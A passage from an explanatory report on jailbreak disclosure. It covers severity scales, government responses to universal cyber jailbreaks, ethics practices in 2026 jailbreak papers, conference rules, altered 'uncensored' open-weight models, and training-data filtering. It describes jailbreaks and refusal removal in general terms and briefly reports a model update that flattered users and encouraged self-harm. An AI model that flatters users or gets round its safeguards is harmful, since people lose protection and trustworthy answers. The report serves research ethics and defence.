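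The scale also has gaps within computer crime. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or social engineering that involves no malware, so the scale is little help in judging the severity of a jailbreak that makes a model produce convincing scams in large numbers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a revision of Anthropic's draft. It closely resembles the draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to write it. Like the draft, it covers only cyber misuse and compares each jailbreak with what attackers can already get. It scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four measures, two for severity (capability gain and scope) and two for likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery).

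In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can reach a high total because it is broad, easy and public. The Forum clearly improves on this by using the capability gain to set a maximum as well as a minimum for the final rating, so a trivial jailbreak can't be rated very high just because it is well known.

The Forum also gives the top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. This criterion is closer to the administration's worry about Fable 5, because it measures how much of the blocked ability becomes available. According to Anthropic's evidence, very little of it was available in June.

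Under the Forum's framework, a zero means that a developer should handle the finding through its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless or can be ignored. Handling Amazon's report that way would have been reasonable. The framework is a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### The jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government reacted differently to jailbreaks that appear to have been more serious. In July 2026 it became public that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that the institute found them in every round of testing before launch, and that they worked on long tasks without any apparent loss of the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks, took measures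 against them and released the model, and the US government issued no order like the one against Fable 5.

These jailbreaks would almost certainly outrank Amazon's on the draft scale. They were broad by definition. The capability gain was probably above zero, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the new models as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity. CJS-0 and CJS-4 both seem unlikely, the latter because the jailbreaks would have scored low for discoverability while the institute kept them confidential.

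There are good reasons for the different response. The institute found the problems before the model's public release, so OpenAI could work on them without withdrawing anything from customers. OpenAI also judged that the model could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. If the administration cared mainly about what the models could do without their safeguards, it may have regarded a broken safeguard on Sol as less dangerous than a weakened one on Fable 5. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, and Techzine reports that OpenAI chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6.

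Timing doesn't explain everything, though. In May, the institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards for public use. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. That didn't lead to a suspension either. Politics may have played a part in June. Kahn repeats an unnamed source's claim, first reported by Axios, that the administration resented Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to review the report because it regarded her as a radical Democrat. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of a motive, but the government can't easily rebut it because it has published no technical reasons.

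Finding a universal jailbreak is also a poor trigger for government action by itself, because a rule that punished every discovery would most heavily penalise the developers who invited the best testers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a separate test in which an automated search using publicly documented techniques found no universal jailbreak in either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. The institute's specialists succeeded with Sol where this search failed, so the absence of a known universal jailbreak may only mean that nobody skilled enough has looked for long enough.

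### What this means for researchers

Before June 2026, researchers who reported a jailbreak privately could expect the developer to fix it, dispute it or ignore it. Now they also have to consider that a government may withdraw the model. Few researchers have a chief executive who can call the White House, as Amazon's did, but their reports can now reach officials without one because Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response.

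The promise is a good one because governments should hear about serious jailbreaks. It would be better if Anthropic also told researchers when it passes on their work and let them check how it describes their findings. "Bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards" could describe either a CJS-0 or a CJS-4, and an official who has an hour to make a decision may not ask how severe the jailbreak was.

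A researcher can reduce the risk that her report is misunderstood. If Marta were reporting a cyber jailbreak today, she should try the same tasks on an open-weight model on her university's computers and include the results, even if they make her discovery look less impressive. She should say which harmful tasks she tried without success and which she never tried. It would also help if she scored the jailbreak on each of the four measures and explained each score in a sentence, so that a developer that disagrees has to say where. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is an obvious place to try this.

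The prospect of a suspension could also distort what people report. A competitor might exaggerate a minor jailbreak to get a rival's model withdrawn, which is another reason to have an independent grader. A researcher who depends on the model might not report a serious jailbreak. Developers might write stricter confidentiality agreements or invite fewer outsiders to test their models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to licensing in practice, and that companies would learn not to cross the White House. If they also learn that an honest report can get a product suspended, the government will hear about fewer jailbreaks, and later.

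A published procedure would remove much of this fear. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The company would benefit from any process that makes suspension harder, but it is right about this. An emergency order could last a few days while an independent body repeated the tests, then lapse unless the government gave its reasons. The government could keep the method secret and still publish the severity score, the models used for comparison and the name of the body that did the work.

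The order also excluded people who might have helped settle the dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but its foreign staff could not have used the model to check Amazon's claim unless they were granted an exception. Any future order of this kind should exempt approved testers of any nationality from the start.

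## What do researchers withhold in practice, and what do conferences require?

A researcher who has reported a jailbreak still has to decide how much of it to put in her paper. At a minimum, she can say in general terms that a weakness exists. She can add aggregate results, such as how often the attack succeeded against each model, which show the size of the problem without showing how to cause it. She can also include redacted examples, which leave out the dangerous details but let readers check that the model's answers were harmful. She can offer the full material on request to people she trusts. Finally, she can publish everything, including the prompts, the code and, if she changed an open-weight model, the altered model.

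The materials that a paper might publish carry very different risks. A published prompt works until the developer blocks it, but code that generates prompts can keep producing new ones, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot undo changes that others make to their copies. A paper that withholds its prompts but releases the code that generates them may therefore give attackers the more useful of the two.

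### Six ethics statements from 2026

Researchers often include an ethics statement in a paper to explain the risks of the work and what they did about them. The statements in six papers from 2026 show how much practice varies: *ADVERSA*, *ContextualJailbreak*, *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, *REPRO* and the paper by Rivasseau, who had trouble getting replies from Anthropic and Google. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* is about prompt injection and the others are about jailbreaks. The six papers are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each practice is.

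| Paper | Were developers told? | Systems tested | Successful prompts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* (March) | No | Live services from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Withheld, but available on request | Public repository without those prompts |
| *ContextualJailbreak* (May) | Yes, date not stated | Not stated | Shared only with affected developers | Not stated |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (June) | Yes, on 21 January, before submission | Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | Templates released | Not stated |
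| Rivasseau (September) | Yes, in April and May | Widely used commercial models | Withheld for the time being | Not stated |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September) | Some, with other notices still to go out | Several commercial products, among other systems | Withheld | On request, for vetted researchers |
| *REPRO* (October) | No | Commercial models | Full collection withheld, but available to the developers on request | Released, with starting prompts |

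None of the six statements describes a study confined to open-weight models.

The two papers whose researchers notified nobody, *ADVERSA* and *REPRO*, both argue that they had found nothing new. *ADVERSA* describes its successful approaches as widely known and not specific to any one model. *REPRO* took its methods from published work and its harmful requests from public benchmarks that developers already use. Its researchers intend to notify developers if they find a previously unreported kind of attack.

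This is a weak reason for not notifying developers. *ADVERSA* withholds the exact wording of its prompts because it could give attackers practical help, but the same wording would also help the developer. A company may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that it works on its current model. *REPRO* offers its full collection to any developer whose model it tested, but the developer has to come across the paper first. Both papers at least admit that nobody was notified, so readers can object. *REPRO* also calls its decision an ongoing judgement and invites comments on it.

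Telling developers about an attack and withholding its prompts are separate choices. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* reports that its researchers contacted four companies about five months before the paper appeared. They still released their prompt templates because, they said, defenders need them to understand what gets past current filters. The *ADVERSA* researchers withheld their prompts but did not contact developers. The *REPRO* researchers told nobody and also released their code, which they say others can use to generate their own collections of attacks. Withholding the original collection therefore does little more than make an attacker spend some time and computation generating another.

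*ContextualJailbreak* comes closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure, since only the affected developers receive its successful prompts. Its statement also discusses who else the work might harm, including the researchers, who may find the models' answers distressing. They used automated scoring partly to reduce that exposure. The statement gives no date for the disclosure, so readers can't tell how long the developers had to respond.

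*Defusing Explosive Prompts* appeared online before all the affected companies had been notified. It gives only aggregate success rates and says the rest will be kept from the public until every company has had a standard period for repairs. This is a reasonable way to establish who found something first without equipping anyone to use it, provided the remaining companies are notified.

### What larger studies found

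In the most relevant systematic study, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. They estimate that this sample covers about a third of such work at the main language-processing conferences. None of the papers reported that the researchers had told an affected company before publishing. Just over half (41) didn't discuss ethics, and only 37 per cent mentioned possible misuse of the work.

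These results are bad, but not quite as bad as they look. Many of the papers attacked older open models, or small ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often little for a company to do. The sample also covers several kinds of attack besides jailbreaks, and some researchers may have notified a company without mentioning it. But Lent and colleagues found the same lack of reported disclosure in papers on newer commercial models.

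In four of the six papers from 2026, the researchers had told at least some developers. This suggests that habits are improving but doesn't establish it, because all six papers have ethics statements, while half of the earlier ones didn't discuss ethics.

Lent and colleagues also criticised the field for releasing too little. In 36 per cent of the papers, the code was missing or unusable. They argue that attackers will make time to rebuild a method from its description, while defenders are too busy to do so. They recommend that researchers notify companies 60 to 90 days before publication, state in the paper that they did, and release code where appropriate or explain why not. One obstacle to notifying companies is that the field rewards researchers for testing as many models as possible, and each additional developer has to be contacted individually.

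Authors who are required to discuss risks may still give them little thought. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language processing, makes authors complete a checklist on responsible research. It began publishing the completed checklists with accepted papers at its EMNLP conference in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao analysed 73,922 of the responses and found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work (*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, 2026).

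Jinnath and Zhao take this as evidence of surface compliance. Some of the dismissals are probably honest, because most language-processing papers have nothing to do with attacks, and ACL expects many to be basic research with no particular application. But when more than half of authors give that answer, a reviewer can easily overlook the few who should not have given it.

### A benchmark with secret questions

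MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, does not publish the attack prompts from its jailbreak benchmark, to keep the test valid as well as to avoid helping malicious users. The benchmark measures how much less safely a model behaves under attack than in ordinary use. Version 0.5 tested 39 models on text and five on combinations of text and images.

If misuse were the only worry, MLCommons could give the prompts to every developer. But a developer that had them could train its model to resist those exact prompts, which would raise the model's score without making it much safer.

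MLCommons also anonymised the results of version 0.5. This was fair to the developers, because the AI system that graded the answers had a false-safe rate of 17.1 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 per cent. MLCommons itself thought these rates too high for important decisions. However, customers can't use anonymous results to avoid a weak model.

For version 1.0, MLCommons planned more accurate grading, public leaderboards that identify the models, and a stronger framework for coordinated disclosure. It published its responsible disclosure policy in June 2026, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published that October, cites the policy. Publishing the policy first was sensible because a leaderboard that identifies weak models also shows attackers which ones to try first.

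### The Menlo Report

Some of the rules researchers now follow come from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Research ethics had developed mainly around experiments on people, who can be asked for consent, but security research often affects people who never take part in it, such as the customers of a bank whose software has a flaw. The Menlo Report adapted three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement that underlies American rules on medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth.

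The first principle, respect for persons, requires researchers to seek consent where they can and to consider people whom the work affects only indirectly, such as a stranger whose website an AI agent happens to visit during a test. Beneficence means weighing the likely benefits and harms in advance and then reducing the harms, for example by warning a developer before publication. Justice concerns who bears the burdens, so researchers shouldn't choose a target merely because it is unlikely to complain. The added principle, respect for law and public interest, covers obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

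The principles can conflict, since beneficence may be a reason to withhold a jailbreak that researchers would otherwise publish in full to be open about their methods. The Menlo Report doesn't settle such cases, but it asks researchers to identify everyone with a stake in the work and consider each of them. Lent and colleagues draw on it to warn that the most ethical choice may be against the researcher's own interests. Rivasseau cites it as a reason for reporting his findings to the companies.

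Its influence is clearest in computer security, where several scandals made conferences stricter. In one, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system to see whether the volunteers who maintain it would notice, without getting their consent. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that the USENIX Security conference required every paper submitted for 2026 to include an analysis of the people it might affect. Machine-learning conferences also draw on other sources. ICLR credits the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and several codes of research integrity.

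### What the conferences require

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine-learning conferences, and USENIX Security is one of the four leading conferences in computer security. The current rules for these conferences and ACL are in several documents, including the NeurIPS handbook (2026), ICML's *Research Ethics*, ICLR's author guidelines, the ACL Rolling Review checklist and USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

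| Conference | Ethics statement and review | Telling affected developers | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required; ethics reviewers advise on papers that others flag | Follow the system owner's disclosure procedure | Code encouraged; enough information to reproduce the results |
| ICML 2026 | Authors discuss risks directly associated with the work; reviewers can flag concerns | No rule of its own, but it refers authors to the NeurIPS code | No requirement in its ethics rules |
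| ICLR 2027 | Statement recommended; authors must accept the code of ethics | Disclose potential problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy the system | Code encouraged |
| ACL conferences | Checklist required | No specific rule in the checklist | Checklist suggests controlled access to risky models |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix encouraged | No specific rule in the call, which points to the 2026 ethics guidelines | Public release required, with exceptions that include adversarial risk |

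NeurIPS has the clearest rule on disclosure, but the rule depends on the system's owner having a suitable procedure. Most AI companies' policies don't mention jailbreaks, and Anthropic's private bounty for biological jailbreaks forbids publication without the company's consent. A researcher who followed the bounty's terms might never be able to present her paper. NeurIPS should instead ask researchers to give the developer reasonable notice and to briefly describe any reply.

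The conferences also have limited power to enforce their rules. At NeurIPS, ethics review is a second round, held mainly when the ordinary reviewers flag a paper, according to the call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). Ethics reviewers can't reject papers, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's published status later. But NeurIPS, ICLR and USENIX all let authors post their papers online before or during review, so a full jailbreak method may have been public for months by the time a conference rejects the paper.

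ACL's checklist is even milder. It lists adversarial attacks as a possible risk and suggests publishing defences alongside them, but authors may answer "no" to the question about risks if they justify that answer. Submissions that systematically lack such justifications can be rejected without review.

Testing without permission can also count against a paper. ICML lists terms of use among the legal matters that reviewers may flag. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* cites a rule against using computing resources without authorisation unless "compelled by the public good". That exception could protect a researcher who broke a developer's terms to expose a serious danger, even though the law doesn't clearly protect her. It probably wouldn't excuse exposing users' private data in the process. One example of a violation in the guidelines is researchers using a deceptive account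 to collect private posts, then publishing them with the usernames attached.

Papers for ICLR 2027 were due on 16 September 2026, and public discussion of them opened 43 days later, on 29 October. A researcher who waited until the day she submitted to notify a developer would have given it less than the 60 days that Lent and colleagues recommend as a minimum. Withdrawing the paper would not have solved the problem, because ICLR keeps withdrawn papers online and reveals their authors' names.

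USENIX Security required three written assurances and an ethics appendix of up to one page for 2026, but made the appendix optional for 2027. The organisers expect most research to use established methods and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. That makes sense for a routine study of network traffic, but a paper on a universal jailbreak plainly belongs in the riskier group and should include the appendix. Reviewers can still ask for an appendix and can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

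USENIX is also the most flexible on timing. It normally publishes papers from its first round soon after the final versions arrive, in January 2027. Authors can ask it to wait until the conference opens on 11 August, which gives a developer nearly seven more months.

### Checking a result without the prompts

Withheld prompts make it hard for reviewers and readers to check a jailbreak result. They need to check because an automated grader can easily misjudge whether a model's answer was harmful, as the error rates of MLCommons' early grader show. Someone who doubts the results in *ADVERSA* can't repeat the tests without asking its author for the prompts. The NeurIPS and ICLR codes both call for reproducible results, but neither explains what to do when the withheld material is dangerous.

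USENIX could reject even accepted papers under its *Ethics and open science policy* if their authors didn't share their data and code publicly and permanently. The 2027 call still makes acceptance conditional on releasing whatever can be public, but it allows authors to withhold material because of adversarial risk. They have to explain what they are withholding and why.

Publishing the prompts used to attack a hosted model is less useful for reproducing results, since they may stop working once the developer changes the system. With an open-weight model, anyone can keep the version that the researchers tested, so published prompts are more useful for checking results but also remain dangerous for longer.

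Controlled sharing is meant to let some people check the work without giving it to everyone. *ADVERSA* offers its full materials to researchers who want to replicate the study, and summaries of two especially sensitive test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers". *Defusing Explosive Prompts* offers its detector and the program that generated its test cases to vetted researchers for defensive work. Neither statement specifies who qualifies or how the vetting works. An author who handles requests alone can turn away a critic, be fooled by an impostor or stop answering email. Researchers without a university address will probably find it hardest to get access, as they do under developers' own schemes.

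Conferences can let reviewers check material that authors don't publish. USENIX asks authors to submit their materials for review wherever possible, including those they don't intend to publish, and requires reviewers to keep them confidential. Under this rule, Marta, the student who withheld her prompts, could have shown them to her reviewers, who instead had to take part of her paper on trust. ICLR has a less formal equivalent, in which authors can post a link to their code that only the reviewers and the organisers handling the paper can see.

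Reading a jailbreak prompt doesn't show a reviewer whether it works, but running it against a hosted model may break the developer's terms of service, as the original research may have done. Developers should authorise a small committee at each major conference to repeat such tests on the models concerned. The committee could then publish the success rate it observed beside the paper, giving readers an independent check without revealing the prompts.

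Researchers who want to build on the work would still need the prompts after the conference ends. Authors are poorly placed to store them long-term, since students graduate and change addresses. A government institute, or a clearing house that already verifies identities, could hold the material under published rules and explain any refused request.

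## What can still be controlled once tools and altered models are public?

A conference can keep a jailbreak's prompts confidential, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and which the company could not have recalled.

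Coordinated disclosure does little for open-weight models. An embargo is much less useful if attackers can keep the unrepaired copy. Researchers also don't need permission to test their own copies, so no testing programme sets terms for when they report or publish.

Disclosure still helps when a flaw harms whoever runs the model. A hospital whose model leaks patients' records after reading a malicious document will want the corrected version, but someone who wants help with a crime will not. Companies that host open-weight models for others can also add filters, so a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak should tell the largest of these companies as well as the developer.

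### How many altered models are there?

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models with words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered" in their names, tags or descriptions. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 model repositories from 1,303 accounts. In his tests, 20 of these models complied with an average of 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for five unaltered models.

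The repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads, while one popular unaltered model had 38.4 million by itself. A person who runs a model on several machines may download it several times. Many repositories held repackaged copies of the same model, and some of the models were probably made for fiction, since the search terms included "roleplay". The two-page annotation that the journal published in January 2026 is also worth checking for anyone who needs the exact figures.

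For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. The company counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. No human checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

Other totals appear in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), in the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) and in the newsletter Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The totals differ partly because they are counts of different things.

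| Count | Date | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models that a program identified after learning from a small set of examples | More than 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models, without copies | 3,471 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models listed under one method of refusal removal | More than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
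| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models carrying any of several tags for missing safeguards | More than 6,500 |

The 10a Labs figure is the best estimate of how often someone has removed a model's refusals and published the result. It is approximate, because two repositories can contain the same model and the company looked only at Hugging Face. The larger totals are more useful for judging how easy it is to find an altered model.

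Sokhansanj saw growth slow in 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new models to alter. But according to 10a Labs, the number of original altered models published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after a program automated the work in November 2025.

Most of the danger probably comes from a few of these models. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. But Hugging Face also hosts altered versions of GLM-5.3, a much more capable Chinese model. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts.

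### What people use them for

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The company classified a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious included content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, so the category may include programs that break no law. Public code also shows very little about how people use a model in private.

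Some uses of altered models are plainly legitimate. Security testers may need a model that will imitate an attacker, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Safety evaluators need models that don't refuse, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do, such as help someone make a weapon.

Altered models are also useful for studying over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. If the original model declines a question about medication doses and the altered version answers it well, the original's safety training probably caused the refusal. If the altered version's answer is nonsense, the original may have been right to decline.

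A university or a large security company could alter its own copy of a model for this work, or identify itself to obtain an altered copy. Independent researchers and small firms would lose the most if ready-made public copies disappeared.

### Licences

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it releases, but few do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Most relied on standard licences, often permissive ones, with no rules about how people may use the model. Licences frequently didn't mention safety.

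Conditions don't seem to deter many people. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid removing its safety measures, yet Sokhansanj counted 4,386 altered versions of Llama models, by far the most of any family. Some of those came from earlier releases, whose terms may have differed. Developers sometimes make users log in before downloading, but Sokhansanj points out that copies uploaded by other people don't necessarily require this, so users can avoid having their downloads tracked.

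To enforce a licence, a developer would first have to identify an anonymous uploader, who may live in another country. The developer might also have to prove where the model came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, which could help. Licences have more effect on businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They can also give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a model if the developer complains.

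### Platforms that host models and code

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because the person may have had another purpose. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others up.

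Hugging Face has milder options than removing a model that its community flags as high risk. It considers making the model less prominent, asking the uploader to make it private, or requiring users to get permission before downloading it. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) also lets the site moderate kinds of content that its rules don't list, so it could restrict altered models without writing a new rule.

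GitHub is more permissive. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows dual-use security research, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. It restricts such material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring a login, and tries to make the restriction temporary. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans AI projects that promote the creation of child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To judge whether a project does this, GitHub considers how it is configured and marketed, among other things. A program that removes a model's refusals in general and advertises none of those uses doesn't obviously break either policy.

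Rules based on a model's stated purpose are easy to evade, since an uploader can delete the word "offensive" from the description without changing the model. It is better to judge a model by what it can do. Hosts would struggle to examine thousands of altered models, as Casper and colleagues note, but they could start with the few dozen originals. Removing refusals mostly exposes abilities a model already has, so a host could test each original once with its refusals removed, then restrict access to all altered versions of any original that proves dangerous. The host would still need to check models retrained to add new skills separately.

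Removing models from one site may only move them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Civitai announced the ban in advance, and its users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to uploaders, but in this case it also helped them get around the ban.

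10a Labs thinks altered language models would survive in much the same way. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually posted by somebody else, so deleting the original achieves little. However, three accounts posted 52 per cent of the copies. One of the three has since vanished from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that the models persist elsewhere but doesn't count how many, though a count would have been a good test of whether removal works.

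Other evidence also suggests that inconvenience matters. The number of new GitHub programs using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models and coincided with improvements to a registry that lets people install a model with one command. The documentation for 43 per cent of the programs mentions that registry, while only 14 per cent mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. If the registry stopped listing altered models, many casual users would probably give up, though a skilled attacker might be delayed by only an afternoon.

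Some companies now sell access to altered models over the internet. SC Media reported in September 2026 that one such company, whose customers include security testers, offered an optional moderation layer but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Such a service restores some of the control that is lost when weights are open, because its operator can check who its customers are and close their accounts, and a regulator would know whom to contact.

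### Interpretability tools

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for anyone to download. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders are small networks that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. DeepMind said the cost of training such tools had limited research outside industry, and that it hoped to make ambitious safety work easier for others. In December 2025, it released a second version for Gemma 3 and suggested using it to study jailbreaks and refusals, among other things.

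Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025 when it released a library for circuit tracing, which maps some of the internal steps that lead a model to an answer. It said understanding of AI lagged far behind progress in capabilities, and it wanted to help the wider community catch up. The library also lets users change parts of a model's internal activity to test an explanation. It works on open-weight models, and Anthropic did not release Claude's weights with it.

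Goodfire, the company now studying OpenAI's models during training, took a more restrictive approach with a service it launched in December 2024. Customers could adjust the internal features of a Llama model that ran on Goodfire's computers. The company removed features associated with harmful content and monitored what customers sent and received. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features.

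These policies are less contradictory than they look. Anyone who can run Gemma Scope already has the Gemma weights and could retrain the model to stop refusing, so withholding the tool would have prevented little harm and greatly hindered outside researchers. Goodfire provided a working model as well as a tool, so without screening it would have supplied harmful answers itself. But its screening couldn't stop someone from downloading the same Llama model and altering it themselves. Screening would matter much more for a hosted model with private weights, where users have no other way to change the model's internals. A developer that offered such a service for its best model should screen users carefully and limit which features they can change.

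### The decision to release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights. Other people will probably remove the model's refusals, so the developer should decide whether to release the model as if it were releasing the altered version. It should therefore test what the model can do after someone has tried to retrain it for harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Testing only the unaltered model could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that do well in the test but disappear once the model is altered.

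A developer can also release a model in stages. It might first offer the model as a hosted service, watch for unexpected misuse and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Ordinary coordinated disclosure still works for outside researchers during the hosted period. However, the public has to wait longer for the weights, and a few months of hosted use won't reveal everything people might do with them.

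Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between releasing a model and withholding it. For example, a developer could keep part of the model on its own servers so that nobody could run it independently. Constant communication with those servers would slow the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. It is not well understood how large the private part would have to be.

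### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that does release the weights can try to make some of the model's safety survive alteration. According to Casper and colleagues, when outside testers retrain models to undo safeguards added after the main training, even the best safeguards last only several hundred steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering text related to biological threats out of their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A keyword search picked out suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then restored some harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version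 removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard the researchers had added after training.

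This is a large improvement, but running 10,000 steps is not very hard. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good material to retrain on would be harder. The dataset they used, with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, which would have given an attacker a convenient start.

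Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, so a search engine may give a filtered model some of the information that filtering kept out. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied passages. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, and it didn't test whether anyone could make a weapon with the models' help.

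Newer results suggest that data filtering may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about 30 times less computation. The filtered models kept their general abilities, and the researchers could still train them to refuse medical questions, although some people had worried that a model couldn't learn to refuse what it didn't understand.

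Filtering training data also works on models that don't use human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. The models became worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. All these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

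Filtering training data suits biology because a developer can leave out much of virology and still have a useful general assistant. It does little to prevent abusive language or a willingness to help with crimes, which don't depend on specialised facts. Hacking may be the hardest case, because the knowledge needed to attack software is closely tied to the knowledge needed to write and defend it. A developer that filtered out enough to make its model useless to hackers might also make it bad at programming, and few people would download it.

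## Should methods for removing a model's refusals be published?

Developers can do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so what researchers publish about removing its refusals matters a lot. Researchers should nearly always publish the finding that a model's refusals are fragile, but almost never an altered model that could help someone do serious harm. Whether to publish the method is harder to decide, because the details other scientists need to check the result also let anyone else repeat it.

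### The case for publication

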